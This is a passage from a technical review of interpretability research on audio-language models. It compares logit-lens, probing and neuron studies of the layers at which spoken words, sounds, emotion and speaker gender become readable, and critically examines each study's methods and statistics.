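Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio both have 32 layers, and transcript words start to appear in noticeable numbers around 63% of the way through them. In one case, Ultravox's last probed layer produced "the House of Commons in July" where the speaker mentioned the House of Commons and a date in April. Qwen2-Audio's output was more fragmented and mixed several languages.

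These percentages are not comparable with those for the interleaved models. If a word is the top token at two of its six positions, Sternberg and colleagues count it as fully recovered, while Billa's measure counts only a third of the six top tokens as matching the transcript. Billa's measure also gives credit for a common word such as "the" wherever it appears in the transcript. For Qwen2-Audio, the measure covered all input positions, not just the audio ones, which may have lowered the score.

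Billa then gave the text read from layer 31 of Ultravox to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B. On news topics, the copy was right 88.1% of the time and Ultravox itself 86.7%. On sentiment, the copy was right 51.3% of the time, close to guessing, while Ultravox got 84.2%. The readable words are therefore enough to identify a topic, but they leave out information that Ultravox has about the sentence, such as negations.

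In Qwen2-Audio, a probe trained to recover the spelling of the transcript recovered about half the characters at layer 0, long before the logit lens found many words. In Ultravox, the probe's score rose from 3% at layer 0 to 20% at layer 31. Billa concludes that Qwen2-Audio's encoder does most of the transcription, while Ultravox's language model has to do more of it. However, the same probe recovered only 26% of characters from the last layer of Whisper's encoder, even though Whisper can transcribe speech accurately from that layer, so a low score is weak evidence that the words are missing.

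Billa also tried to show that the models need these text representations. When Billa removed from nine layers the directions that best predict an utterance's first word, accuracy fell to almost zero on every task. Removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy much less on news topics. But a model that had lost only the speech could still guess, and would be right about half the time on sentiment, so accuracy near zero suggests that the models had stopped giving valid answers. Billa also removed the directions while the models were writing their answers, which may have damaged their ability to produce words in general.

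### Matching audio to the right word in Qwen2.5-Omni

Mousavi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ALAS*, aligned speech with individual words in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, although they didn't read words from the full vocabulary. They ran the model once on a recording and once on its transcript. At each layer, they measured whether the hidden state at an audio position was closer to the word spoken at that moment than to the other words in the transcript. For a transcript of $T$ tokens, the score for one position is

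$$\frac{1}{\log T}\left(-\log\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{z_j}}\right)$$

where $z_j$ is the similarity to token $j$, rescaled so that each position's similarities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $c$ is the correct token. Lower is better. On two tasks that depend on the words spoken, Qwen2.5-Omni did best at layer 22 of 28, or 79% of depth. The curves are nearly flat around their minimum, so the exact layer means little.

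The best scores were 0.90 on one of these tasks and 1.04 on the other. Mousavi and colleagues treat 1 as the score of a model with no information, which would make 1.04 worse than useless. But a score of 1 requires all the similarities to be equal, and the rescaling prevents that. If the similarities are roughly normally distributed and unrelated to the correct word, the expected score is about

$$1 + \frac{0.5}{\log T}$$

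or 1.11 for a transcript of 109 tokens. A score of 1.04 is therefore probably better than chance. Their control supports this, because pairing the recordings with the wrong transcripts raised the score by 0.18.

Qwen2.5-Omni matches parts of a recording to the right words. However, the correct word competes only with the rest of its transcript, not with the full vocabulary, so a good match at layer 22 doesn't mean that the logit lens would produce that word there.

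This kind of matching can also begin before the first decoder layer. *Prompting Large Language Models with Speech Recognition Abilities* (2023) compared the inputs of a LLaMA model trained to transcribe speech with the embeddings of the written words. In its example, the two lined up in the order the words were spoken. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared the overall similarity of speech and text in Qwen2.5-Omni and found the closest match in the middle layers, but its measure doesn't identify individual words.

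Direct readings of audio positions in the Qwen-Omni models mostly describe the sound, not the words spoken. *From Semantics to Readout* (2026) copied hidden states from single audio positions of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni into a separate prompt and had the model describe them. For a position 1.3 seconds into one clip, layer 4 gave "female speech", which identifies the kind of sound but not what the woman was saying.

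Fan and colleagues report a few spoken words in Qwen3-Omni. In one clip the speaker names an organ, and "kidney" is the top token at layer 17, or 35% of depth. Layer 17 is the lowest layer they searched, so the word may have been readable earlier. They also found "assassination" in a clip about Kennedy, and the model's own transcript of that clip contains the word. However, the words they read from a clip about Nixon don't appear in the model's transcript of it. These readings are far from a running transcript, since only 4% to 30% of audio positions across their clips carried the relevant concept in the layers they searched.

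## Do sounds become readable as concepts in the middle layers or only near the end?

To name a recording of a dog barking, a model has to link the sound to the word "dog", which nobody spoke, so the findings on speech may not carry over. The two logit-lens studies behind the conflicting figures of 86% and 12% of depth deal mainly with non-speech sounds, and both found them easiest to read near the end.

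### Names of sounds in the last five layers

Selvakumar and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. They took 500 videos from AudioCaps, a collection of roughly ten-second YouTube clips with human-written descriptions of the sounds. Half the videos kept their own soundtrack. The researchers paired the other half with soundtracks whose descriptions were as dissimilar as possible, so that the model couldn't guess the sounds from the pictures. In one pair, the video shows a dog chasing a chicken across a yard, and the soundtrack is someone typing on a keyboard.

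In a logit-lens analysis of the top token at every audio position and layer, meaningful words emerged in the last five layers, starting about 86% of the way through the model. Many of these tokens named the source of a sound, such as "drill", "engine", "horse" or "keyboard", and some were Chinese. Words for actions, such as "typing" and "neighing", appeared less consistently, and descriptions such as "rock music" were rare.

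This onset is an observation, reported without a layer-by-layer curve or a rule for which tokens count as meaningful. A ten-second soundtrack fills about 250 audio positions in this model, so the lens returns about 9,000 top tokens across the 36 layers. If "keyboard" were the top token at three positions in layer 18, among hundreds of commas and word fragments, a researcher could easily miss it. The names therefore become conspicuous in the last five layers, but isolated ones may appear earlier.

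### What the 61.4% measures

Selvakumar and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to score the captions and the readings. It scores each caption from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the human description of the sounds, ignoring everything about the pictures and deducting points for invented sounds. For the video of the dog and the chicken with the sound of typing, VideoLLaMA 2.1, another audio-visual model, wrote that the main sound was barking and received a score of 0.

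For the readings, the judge assessed only whether the tokens covered the sounds in the description. When sound and video conflicted, the tokens scored 61.4% on this test, while the captions scored 23%. When sound and video matched, the captions scored 60%.

Two graduate students also rated 200 captions, and their ratings of the sound descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.816 with the judge's. That agreement supports the 23%, but not necessarily the 61.4%, because the students didn't rate lists of tokens.

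The swapped soundtracks make it unlikely that the pictures supplied the right words, but some tokens in a long list could still match a description by chance. For example, several of the paper's sound descriptions mention a man speaking, so if a word for speech was the top token somewhere in almost every clip, the judge would often give credit for it. Scoring each clip's tokens against the description of a different clip would show how much of the 61.4% comes from such matches, but Selvakumar and colleagues report no such test.

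The paper found the same gap in two other models when soundtracks were swapped. In MiniCPM-o 2.6, the tokens scored 75.4% and the captions 22.1%. In VideoLLaMA 2.1, the scores were 59.9% and 34.1%. The paper doesn't report at which layers the words appeared in either model, so the replication supports the claim that sounds are readable, but not the claim that they become readable late.

### Real recordings, wrong recordings and silence

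Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3-Omni an easier test, in which the right word only has to outrank three wrong ones. They used 140 clips (83 of sounds and 57 of speech) with multiple-choice questions from MMAU, a benchmark of audio understanding. For each band of layers, they found the best rank that each option's first token reached at any audio position, and took the option with the best rank as the answer read from that band.

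Fan and colleagues then repeated the test with their two controls, silence and a mismatched clip from the same category. The scores are balanced accuracies, which correct for the right answer being in the same position in almost half the questions. Chance is 25%. The middle band covers layers 17 to 38, a range they took from research on text models before looking at their own data.

| Band | Real clip | Silence | Mismatched clip | Real minus silence | Real minus mismatched |
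|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (below 35% of depth) | 41.0% | 38.0% | 31.8% | +3.0 | +9.2 |
| Middle (35–79%) | 40.0% | 21.8% | 32.2% | +18.2 | +7.8 |
| Late (above 79%) | 48.9% | 34.7% | 26.3% | +14.2 | +22.6 |

The right answer is no easier to read in the middle layers than in the early ones. Accuracy with the real clip is 41.0% in the early layers and 40.0% in the middle. Fan and colleagues emphasise that the gap in accuracy between the real clip and silence is largest in the middle, but it widens because accuracy with silence falls by 16 points.

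The real clip's advantage over mismatched clips, however, is about the same in the early and middle bands and almost three times as large in the late band, where accuracy with the real clip is also highest. This comparison better isolates the content of a sound, because the model receives about the same amount of audio in both runs. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the signal keeps growing towards the output by this measure. They claim only that the middle layers separate it most cleanly from the answers the lens would favour without any sound.

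The right recording accounts for 7.8 points of the 18.2-point middle gap, as the other 10.4 remain when the model receives a mismatched clip from the same category. That is a small effect for 140 clips, because each percentage in the table has a standard error of about four points. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance is 0.015 in a paired test, which uses only the clips where just one of the two recordings gave the right answer.

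### Why does silence score 38%?

When the audio is silent, the early layers still give the right answer 38% of the time, well above chance. Fan and colleagues suggest a prior over the printed options as the cause, but this can't be right because the options come after the audio.

A better explanation is that the lens ranks the vocabulary almost the same way in every silent run. The audio positions always receive silence, so if the text before them doesn't change, their hidden states are nearly the same for all 140 questions. A score of 38% means that this one ranking happens to place the right word above the three wrong ones in 38% of the questions. If right answers tend to be common words such as "music", while the wrong options include rarer ones such as "accordion", a lens that favours common tokens will beat chance without any sound.

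The preference doesn't have to be strong. Suppose the right word reaches any given good rank $w$ times as often as each of the wrong words does. In a simple model with independent ranks, the probability that it has the best rank of the four is

$$\frac{w}{w+3}$$

which is 38% for $w \approx 1.84$. Taking the best rank over many positions and layers doesn't create this advantage, because all four options have the same number of chances. In this model it doesn't increase the advantage either. For the same reason, the smaller number of audio positions in the silent runs matters less for the choice among four options than for the ranks themselves.

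A fixed bias toward common words can't be the whole explanation, because the same words score 21.8% in the middle layers and 34.7% in the late ones. The lens's bias would have to change with depth, which is plausible because Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's distortions vary between layers in text models. Repeated answers could make the changes look larger. If "music" were the right answer to 15 of the 140 questions, a change in that one word's ranking could shift the score by several points.

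The drop from 38.0% to 21.8% may therefore reflect where a few words happen to rank, and the claim that the middle layers separate sound most cleanly depends on that drop. One could correct for this without rerunning the model by comparing each option's rank for the real clip with its rank for silence and choosing the option that improves most.

### What begins at 12% of depth?

Fan and colleagues also compared real clips with silence at 49 depths (the decoder's input and its 48 layers). The difference was not significant in the first several layers. It became significant at about 12% of depth, or around layer 6, and was significant at 37 of the 49 depths overall, or 35 after correcting for the number of tests.

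The paper describes the significant depths as concentrated in the middle band, where 18 of 22 layers are significant, compared with 9 of 17 in the early band. But the share in the late band is similar or higher. If the counts of 18 and 9 come from the total of 37 significant depths, all ten late layers are significant. If they come from the 35 that survive the correction, eight of the ten are.

Nine early depths show a significant gap, but the early band as a whole shows a gap of only 3 points, probably because of how bands are scored. A band's score uses each option's best rank at any layer in the band. If the lens ranks "music" 50th at layer 2 with or without sound, "music" can win the whole band in both runs, even if the real recording favours "train" at layer 10. The test by layer was also more lenient because it checked for a difference in only one direction.

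The curve by layer is therefore better evidence than the table for an early onset. But Fan and colleagues report this curve only for the comparison with silence, so part of the gap at 12% may not depend on which sound the model receives.

The model can also prefer the right word among four options while ranking it far down the full vocabulary. In the middle band, the median rank of the right answer was 2,297 with the real clip, 5,040 with a mismatched clip and 26,241 with silence. The recording clearly affects the rank, but in a typical clip more than two thousand tokens still rank above the right answer, too many for it to be found by reading only the top of the list. The sound begins to favour the right word at 12% depth, but the word may become readable much later or not at all.

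### Did the model infer Watergate or hear it?

For individual clips, Fan and colleagues also looked for related words that weren't among the options. Their main example is a clip paired with a question about which president had to resign. When they prompted the model to transcribe the clip, the output was "The ote" followed by a marker for the end of the audio. When they prompted it for a description, the output mentioned a president, a politician and a senator, but neither Nixon nor Watergate.

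The lens made more concepts readable. "Water" and "gate" ranked first at adjacent audio positions, and "scandal" ranked first from the earliest layers. "President" and "Nixon" both reached first place around the boundary between the early and middle layers, and the Chinese word for president, *zǒngtǒng*, remained readable in the middle layers. Nixon was one of the printed options, but the options couldn't have influenced the readings.

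Fan and colleagues conclude that the model inferred the event and then the person. They concede that a failed transcription doesn't prove that the words were never spoken.

The readings look more like spoken words than inferred concepts, though. "Watergate" isn't a single token, and the lens found its two halves at neighbouring moments of the recording. Sternberg and colleagues saw the same split with spoken words, such as "pack" and "istan" for "Pakistan". There is no obvious reason for an inferred concept to split into syllables. Listening to the clip could settle whether the word was spoken.

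In the second clip, a speaker talks about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and the question asks for the city. The clip fills 34 audio positions, which is under three seconds. Words for the event are readable from about 8% of depth, and "Kennedy" appears only in the last layers. The model's transcript contains "the assassination of President John F.", so Fan and colleagues don't count "assassination" or "president" as inferences. They count "Kennedy" as going beyond the transcript, but the model may have predicted it as the obvious next word after "John F.", or the speaker may have said it.

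The answer, "Dallas", appeared at the answer position only in the late layers. Both clips suggest that some spoken words can become readable early in Qwen3-Omni, but they provide little evidence about sounds without words.

### Lions, trains and a whip

Five other examples from Fan and colleagues are more useful here because the recordings contain sounds to identify rather than a spoken answer. For each example, they report the strongest reading in the middle band and the layer where it most stably ranked first. The last column counts the layer and position combinations where the concept ranked in the top eight.

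| Sound | Top reading | Layer | Depth | Times in the top eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | *música* (Spanish) | 18 | 38% | 11 |
| Lion | "lions" | 19 | 40% | 37 |
| Train | "rail" | 19 | 40% | 27 |
| Whip | *biān* (Chinese, "whip") | 32 | 67% | 7 |
| Bird | *niǎolèi* (Chinese, "birds") | 33 | 69% | 12 |

Each of these words ranked first among 152,064 tokens well before the late layers, which is a strict standard. The placebo searches make it unlikely that the readings arose by chance from searching many positions. But Fan and colleagues chose the clips as illustrations, and the table covers only layers 17 to 38, so the readings had to fall in the middle band. The same words may be easier to read in later layers.

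The words also appear at only a minority of audio positions. In the middle band, 5 of the 34 positions in the Kennedy clip carried the relevant concept, as did 10 of 37 in a clip about archaeology. At other positions, the lens often returns noise.

For one recording of a skateboard, the lens output at a single position changes across the layers. It first gives *gǔndòng*, Chinese for "rolling", then "skate" and "skateboard", and later *huáxuě*, "skiing", which disappears without ever ranking first. Fan and colleagues interpret "skiing" as an association with a similar sport. They considered whether it might rise only because its row in the output projection resembles that of "skate". This is possible, since its row is the seventh-closest to that of "skate", but five of the six associations they examined had no such close resemblance. The earlier shift from "rolling" to "skateboard" suggests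 that the model can represent how a sound behaves before it identifies the source.

The best evidence from clips that were not chosen for their readings is the Chinese word for music, *yīnyuè*, which ranked first in 30% of music clips and 6% of the others. So the music itself probably brought the word to the top in the middle layers in roughly a quarter of music clips, which is too many to dismiss the table as a few lucky finds.

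### Chinese names for sounds

Both studies found Chinese words at the audio positions, although Fan and colleagues used clips and questions in English. They counted the top tokens in the middle band across 948 clips, keeping only real words. Of 863,770 readings, 52.6% were English and 38.5% Chinese, and no other language exceeded 4.3%. In one music clip, the word for music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian.

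The logit lens may favour frequent Chinese tokens whatever the input, so Fan and colleagues checked whether particular words depended on the sound. Besides the result for *yīnyuè*, they found that Chinese words for birds appeared 9 to 20 times as often with birdsong as without it.

This check supports the readings for music and birds, but it doesn't show that 38.5% of the model's concepts are Chinese. Only 4% to 30% of positions carry the relevant concept, so most of the 863,770 readings probably don't name anything in the recording, and the percentage may mainly describe the language of these unrelated readings. Counting languages only among words that appear more often with the matching sound would give a better estimate.

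Selvakumar and colleagues found no such mixture of languages in MiniCPM-o 2.6 or VideoLLaMA 2.1, and suggest that the mixture in Qwen comes from its training data. That seems plausible, because Qwen's text training included a lot of Chinese.

The Chinese readings also affect the four-option test, which searches only for the first token of the printed English answer. For a clip of birdsong, *niǎolèi* ("birds") could rank first while "Bird" ranks 3,000th, and the sound would count as hardly readable. The median rank of 2,297 may therefore make the middle layers look less readable than they are. Searching for several translations of the answer would fix this, as long as the wrong options got the same number.

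### Which differences could explain the conflict?

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the onset.

| | Selvakumar and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, 36 layers | Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, 48 layers |
| Recordings | soundtracks from AudioCaps, mainly non-speech sounds | 83 sound clips and 57 speech clips from MMAU |
| Video | yes, half with the wrong soundtrack | none |
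| What counts | the top token describes the sound | the right option has the best rank of four |
| Controls | swapped soundtracks | silence, mismatched clips, placebo words |
| Onset | last five layers, about 86% | about 12% |

The scoring rule probably accounts for most of the gap. In a typical clip from Fan and colleagues, the right answer ranks 2,297th, so counting only the top token would miss it and make the middle layers seem empty. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the right word for a sound might begin to score higher than three others long before it becomes the top token. Counting only top tokens produces late readings in other models too. Billa used this method and found almost no transcript words in the first half of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, and many more towards the end.

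Fan and colleagues repeated their comparison on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a larger version of the model that Selvakumar and colleagues used. The gap between real clips and silence was again small in the early band and large in the middle one (p < 0.001), which makes it less likely that the middle signal is peculiar to Qwen3-Omni. But they don't report the size of the gaps, a result for the late band or a comparison with mismatched clips. They also used silence as the baseline again, so a bias towards certain words could distort this result in the same way.

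The choice of lens also matters, although both studies used the same one. In their work on vision-language models, Krojer and colleagues give the example of a picture of a church tower. The logit lens gave some sensible words at a late layer, but comparing the same hidden states with stored text gave accurate descriptions at every layer. When concepts seem to become readable only in late layers, the reason may therefore be just a late change in their format.

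*From Semantics to Readout* gives more direct evidence for sounds, again from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Its researchers compared audio positions with the model's own text representations of phrases for sound events. Evidence of the events was present before any special training. They also placed individual audio states into a separate prompt, let the model name the sound, and measured how much closer the answer came to the right phrase than an answer without the inserted state:

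$$\Delta = \cos(v_{\text{patched}}, v_{\text{event}}) - \cos(v_{\text{unpatched}}, v_{\text{event}})$$

Each $v$ is a vector that a separate text model computes to represent the meaning of a phrase. After the researchers trained the decoder to say when sounds occur, its answers improved most for states from the early and middle layers. A control that compared the two versions of the model indicated that most of the gain came from the decoder's ability to read the states rather than from changes in the states. Before this training, the model therefore already held information about sounds in those layers that it couldn't easily put into words.

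The type of recording could also shift the onset. The encoder may output a spoken word in a form already close to the word itself, while later layers still have to link a bark to its name. If so, the 57 speech clips could produce much of the early gap in Qwen3-Omni. Fan and colleagues could test this by plotting separate curves for the speech and sound clips.

Video might delay the names in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Its audio positions can attend to earlier pictures, so when a dog appears on screen during the sound of typing, the hidden states may contain traces of both, and "keyboard" may take longer to come top. Selvakumar and colleagues don't report readings for soundtracks without video, which would show whether this happens. (How deep audio-visual information continues to matter is a separate dispute, in which *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) contrasts their late integration with earlier integration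 in vision models.)

Model size and training are also possible causes. Qwen3-Omni has a different encoder, and each of its audio positions covers twice as much sound, so a single position may contain enough of a bark to identify it. No published comparison isolates these factors.

The differences in scoring can explain why one study reports 12% and the other 86%, but not the words that rank first in the middle layers of Qwen3-Omni. The rule that Selvakumar and colleagues used would count "lions" at 40% of depth and *yīnyuè* in 30% of music clips, yet they place meaningful words in the last five layers. Either such words are rarer in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, or they are present but too sparse to stand out among thousands of tokens. Counting the top tokens at every layer of both models, on the same soundtracks with and without video, would distinguish these possibilities.

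## Where do emotion, gender and other properties of the voice become readable?

A listener who hears someone talking about the rain can also tell the speaker's rough age and often their mood. The words don't state these facts, so a model has to derive them from the sound, as it derives "dog" from a bark. The layer where these properties become readable is harder to establish because much of the evidence doesn't come from the audio positions. Researchers often ask the model about the speaker and read the answer position instead. If the right label appears there only in late layers, that shows where the answer forms, but the audio positions may have carried the property since the first layer.

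### Completing "The speaker's gender is"

In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues applied the logit lens to three audio-language models: DeSTA2, Qwen-Audio-Chat and Qwen2-Audio-Instruct. DeSTA2 also receives a written transcript of any speech. The recordings came from SAKURA, a benchmark with 500 clips for each of four properties: the speaker's gender (two labels), emotion (five) and language (eight), and the animal that made a sound (nine).

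Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence such as "The speaker's gender is". The researchers read the lens at "is", where the next word should be the label. They tried the sentence alone, with a question before it, and with both a question and a list of the possible labels.

A layer's information score is the share of clips for which the lens ranks the right label above the others:

$$I^{l} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\,y_n = \arg\max_{y \in Y}\, p_n^{l}(y)\right]$$

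Here $N$ is the number of clips, $Y$ the set of labels, $y_n$ the right label for clip $n$, and $p_n^{l}(y)$ the lens's probability for label $y$ after layer $l$. The bracket counts as 1 if the top label is right and 0 otherwise. The critical layer, at which the model is said to resolve the property, is an average of layer numbers:

$$s^{l} = \max\left(0,\; I^{l} - \frac{1.2}{|Y|}\right), \qquad l^{*} = \frac{\sum_l l\, s^{l}}{\sum_l s^{l}}$$

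For gender, $|Y| = 2$ and the threshold is 60%. Suppose the score is 70% at layer 16, 90% at layer 20 and 80% at layer 24, and below 60% everywhere else. The weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives

$$l^{*} = \frac{16 \times 0.1 + 20 \times 0.3 + 24 \times 0.2}{0.6} \approx 20.7$$

This is the centre of the readable range, which starts at layer 16. The threshold is uneven across properties, because accuracy has to exceed chance by 10 percentage points for gender but by only 2.5 for language.

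Scores generally rose with depth, but they often dropped sharply at some layer and recovered in later layers. Some never recovered, such as the gender score in Qwen-Audio-Chat. In both Qwen models, gender scores were high mainly in the middle-to-late layers and lower outside that range, a pattern the other properties didn't show.

Yang, Ho and colleagues then separated the clips that the models labelled correctly from those they got wrong. For correct answers, the score rose with depth. For wrong answers, it tended to peak partway up and then fall, which they interpret as deeper layers degrading information that earlier layers had encoded. Part of this contrast follows from the method, because the lens at the last layer gives the model's actual prediction, so the score has to end near 100% for correct answers and near 0% for wrong ones. With two genders, a score that stayed around 50% by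 chance and then fell to zero would also look like lost information. Only a peak clearly above chance suggests that earlier layers encoded the right label and deeper layers lost it.

Accuracy tended to be higher when the critical layer came earlier. The correlation was significant in DeSTA2, and the trend held in the two Qwen models for every property except gender. Yang, Ho and colleagues suggest that early resolution leaves more layers to refine the answer. But some properties may be easier, so the model both resolves them earlier and labels them more accurately. There are also at most twelve data points per model, from four properties and three kinds of prompt.

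### How the answer position gets the label

When the model is about to answer, at the word "is", it seems to draw much of what it needs directly from the audio rather than through the preceding word, which names the property. Yang, Ho and colleagues found that the score was usually lower at "gender" than at "is", especially in the last few layers. When they stopped "is" from attending to the audio positions, scores and accuracy dropped notably in most cases.

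Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, found a different balance in four models, including Qwen3-Omni. On multiple-choice questions about audio, the models depended less on the answer attending directly to the audio than on the prompt attending to the audio and the answer attending to the prompt. The two results may be compatible, because Zhang and colleagues blocked attention in only five layers at a time, so the answer could still get the same information from the audio in the other layers.

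Yang, Ho and colleagues also tried to recover labels that the models had lost on the way up. They used 100 clips to find the layer $l$ with the highest score among wrongly labelled clips. For the other 400 clips, they added the answer position's state at that layer to its state five layers higher:

$$h^{l+5} \leftarrow h^{l+5} + \lambda\, h^{l}$$

They tested this on animal sounds in DeSTA2, the hardest combination of model and property. With $\lambda = 1.25$, accuracy rose by 16.3% in relative terms, so a model that was right on 20% of clips would reach about 23%. The method also beat adding states from randomly chosen layers over a wide range of $\lambda$. However, 1.25 seems to be the value that did best on the same 400 clips, which would make the gain look larger than it would be on new ones. The experiment supports the idea that earlier layers hold useful information, but it doesn't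 test any property of the voice.

### Gender is decodable before the first decoder layer

In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the encoder of Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, one of the models in *AudioLens*. From encoder layer 13 onwards, the probes identified the speaker's gender with 100% accuracy, and the information was still present after the adapter. The decoder therefore receives gender in a form that a linear classifier can easily read, but the lens at the answer position detects it mainly in the middle-to-late layers, which probably put the speaker's gender into words rather than recognise it.

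Information about the voice may still have little influence on the answer. Banerjee and colleagues gave several models text that contradicted the speaker's emotion, identity or sarcastic tone. On average, the models followed the text in 78% of cases.

### Does the voice fade after layer 7?

In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two open models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. Both have 28 decoder layers, numbered from 0. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over a recording's audio positions and trained linear probes on the averages to classify the speaker's age group (child or adult), gender and emotion.

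In both models, the probes did well in layers 0 to 6. Accuracy dropped at layer 7, 25% of the way through the model, and kept falling until it was near chance. By contrast, a probe for what the speaker wanted, such as having a light switched on, did poorly up to layer 6, improved sharply at layer 7 and declined from layer 15.

The researchers also recorded the same requests with spoken statements of age, such as "I'm six years old" or "I'm thirty years old". The hidden states for these two ages became less similar at layer 7 and differed most around layer 14. When the recordings differed only in whether a child or an adult was speaking, the states became more similar over the same layers. Yang, Wang and colleagues conclude that layers 0 to 6 carry information about the voice, and that layers 7 to 14 extract the meaning and suppress the voice information.

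Their logit-lens test reads the answer position and checks whether a layer's top three tokens include the first token of the model's eventual reply to a spoken command. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this agreement reached 40% in the middle layers, then rose from layer 21 (75% of depth) towards 100%. In Kimi-Audio, it was zero before layer 19 (68%) and rose sharply at layer 21. These curves show where the model settles on the start of its reply, but they don't measure where it recognises a property of the voice, such as that the speaker is a child.

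Probes on other recordings show the voice fading less completely. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of four speakers saying the same sentences in seven styles, such as happy, sad and whispered. Like Yang, Wang and colleagues, they averaged over the audio positions of Qwen2.5-Omni, but they tested each probe on a speaker it hadn't trained on. With seven styles, chance accuracy is 14.3%.

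| Model | Best encoder layer | After the adapter | Middle of the decoder | Last decoder layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82.0% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85.3% | 81.3% | 78.4% | 73.6% |

The difference may come from the recordings and the probes. Koduru and colleagues used the same sentences in every style, so differences in wording are less likely to affect the probe's results. They also rescaled every coordinate, which keeps a few large ones from dominating. Yang, Wang and colleagues used 100 synthetic recordings per class, with many different sentences. As the layers add information about meaning, a probe trained on so few examples could fail to detect properties of the voice even if they are still there. Age and gender might also fade faster than speaking style. Training one kind of probe on both sets of recordings would separate these explanations.

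### Training only some of the layers

Yang, Wang and colleagues also trained the models to take the speaker into account, which indirectly tests how far up the layers information about the voice survives. They synthesised 9,000 recordings in which contrasting voices ask the same question, and used GPT-4.1 to write a suitable reply for each voice. For example, if a child asks how to fix a lamp, the reply should suggest getting an adult to help.

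GPT-4.1 also judged the trained models. A reply scores 1 if it suits the speaker, 0 if it is general, and −1 if it suits the wrong kind of speaker. The table gives the average score for each set of trained layers.

| Layers trained | Qwen2.5-Omni: age | Gender | Emotion | Kimi-Audio: age | Gender | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 0.085 | 0.018 |
| 0–6 | 0.925 | 0.950 | 0.348 | 0.920 | 0.875 | 0.460 |
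| 7–14 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.368 | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.310 |
| 0–14 | 0.960 | 0.945 | 0.460 | 0.915 | 0.970 | 0.623 |
| 15–27 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 20–27 | 0.575 | 0.590 | −0.080 | −0.040 | −0.045 | −0.240 |
| All | 0.915 | 0.955 | 0.393 | 0.890 | 0.950 | 0.623 |

Yang, Wang and colleagues take the poor results of the upper layers as support for their division. But the score of 0.745 for age in Qwen2.5-Omni also shows that information about the voice still reaches layer 15. Training layers 15 to 27 doesn't change the layers below. If the output of layer 14 no longer contained the speaker's age, the upper layers couldn't learn to answer a child and an adult differently, and a model that gives both the same reply should score around zero, or somewhat more if it hedges. The scores for layers 20 to 27 suggest that some information about age and gender even reaches layer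 20. Earlier layers could have copied it from the audio to text positions, which the probes didn't cover. In Kimi-Audio, training the upper layers achieved nothing, so the information had either disappeared or become too hard for these layers to use.

The full method trains layers 0 to 14 and adds classifiers at layer 14 that predict the speaker's properties during training. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it scored 0.945 for age, 0.965 for gender and 0.503 for emotion. Training all the layers with the same classifiers gave similar scores of 0.925, 0.960 and 0.482. The main practical gain came from training on the voice at all. On 70 requests that are risky for children, spoken in a child's voice, the share of suitable replies rose from 7.1% to 97.1% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 4.3% to 98.6% in Kimi-Audio.

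### A mood the model can hear but names differently

Koduru and colleagues asked the models to describe the tone of each recording in their own words. Qwen2.5-Omni's description matched the style in 53.7% of cases and Qwen2-Audio's in 19.7%, although speaking style was slightly easier to decode from the upper layers of Qwen2-Audio. For whispered speech, Qwen2.5-Omni matched in 93.9% of cases and Qwen2-Audio in 1.2%. Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2.5-Omni being trained to produce speech as well as text. That is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, including their language models and training data.

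Some misses occur because the model's word for a voice differs from the label. In one example, Qwen2.5-Omni described sad speech as "sleepy", presumably because it was slow and low in energy. A logit-lens search for "sad" could miss this even if the model represented those features of the voice well. Any closed set of labels has the same problem, which is probably worse for moods than for animals because the boundaries between moods are less clear.

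### Neurons that respond to one emotion

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, studied individual neurons in the feed-forward networks of Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. They used clips that the model had labelled correctly and selected, for each emotion, the 0.5% of neurons whose activity differed most between that emotion and the others.

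Some neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni contribute to recognising particular emotions. Switching off the neurons for one emotion lowered accuracy on that emotion by 13.5 percentage points, while accuracy on the others rose by 1.8 points on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by only 0.3 points.

The selected neurons clustered in layer 0, layers 6 to 8 and layers 19 to 22 of the 28-layer decoders, with few in layers 15 to 18. The early clusters fit the idea that information about the voice is strongest near the input, and the late one is close to where Qwen2.5-Omni's reply becomes fixed. But Zhao and colleagues switched off the selected neurons in all layers at once, so the experiment can't show which cluster matters most. They also pooled activity across positions, so it can't show whether the late cluster responds to the voice or to the label the model is about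 to write.

*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) reports that the neurons most specific to a SAKURA label in audio coincide with those most specific to it in text, and that removing them selectively impairs recognition. This match could help explain how a heard property becomes a word. For gender, however, the paper's test can't show whether the match is specific to the right label, because with two labels the smallest possible p-value is 0.5.

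### The same clip as sound and as a caption

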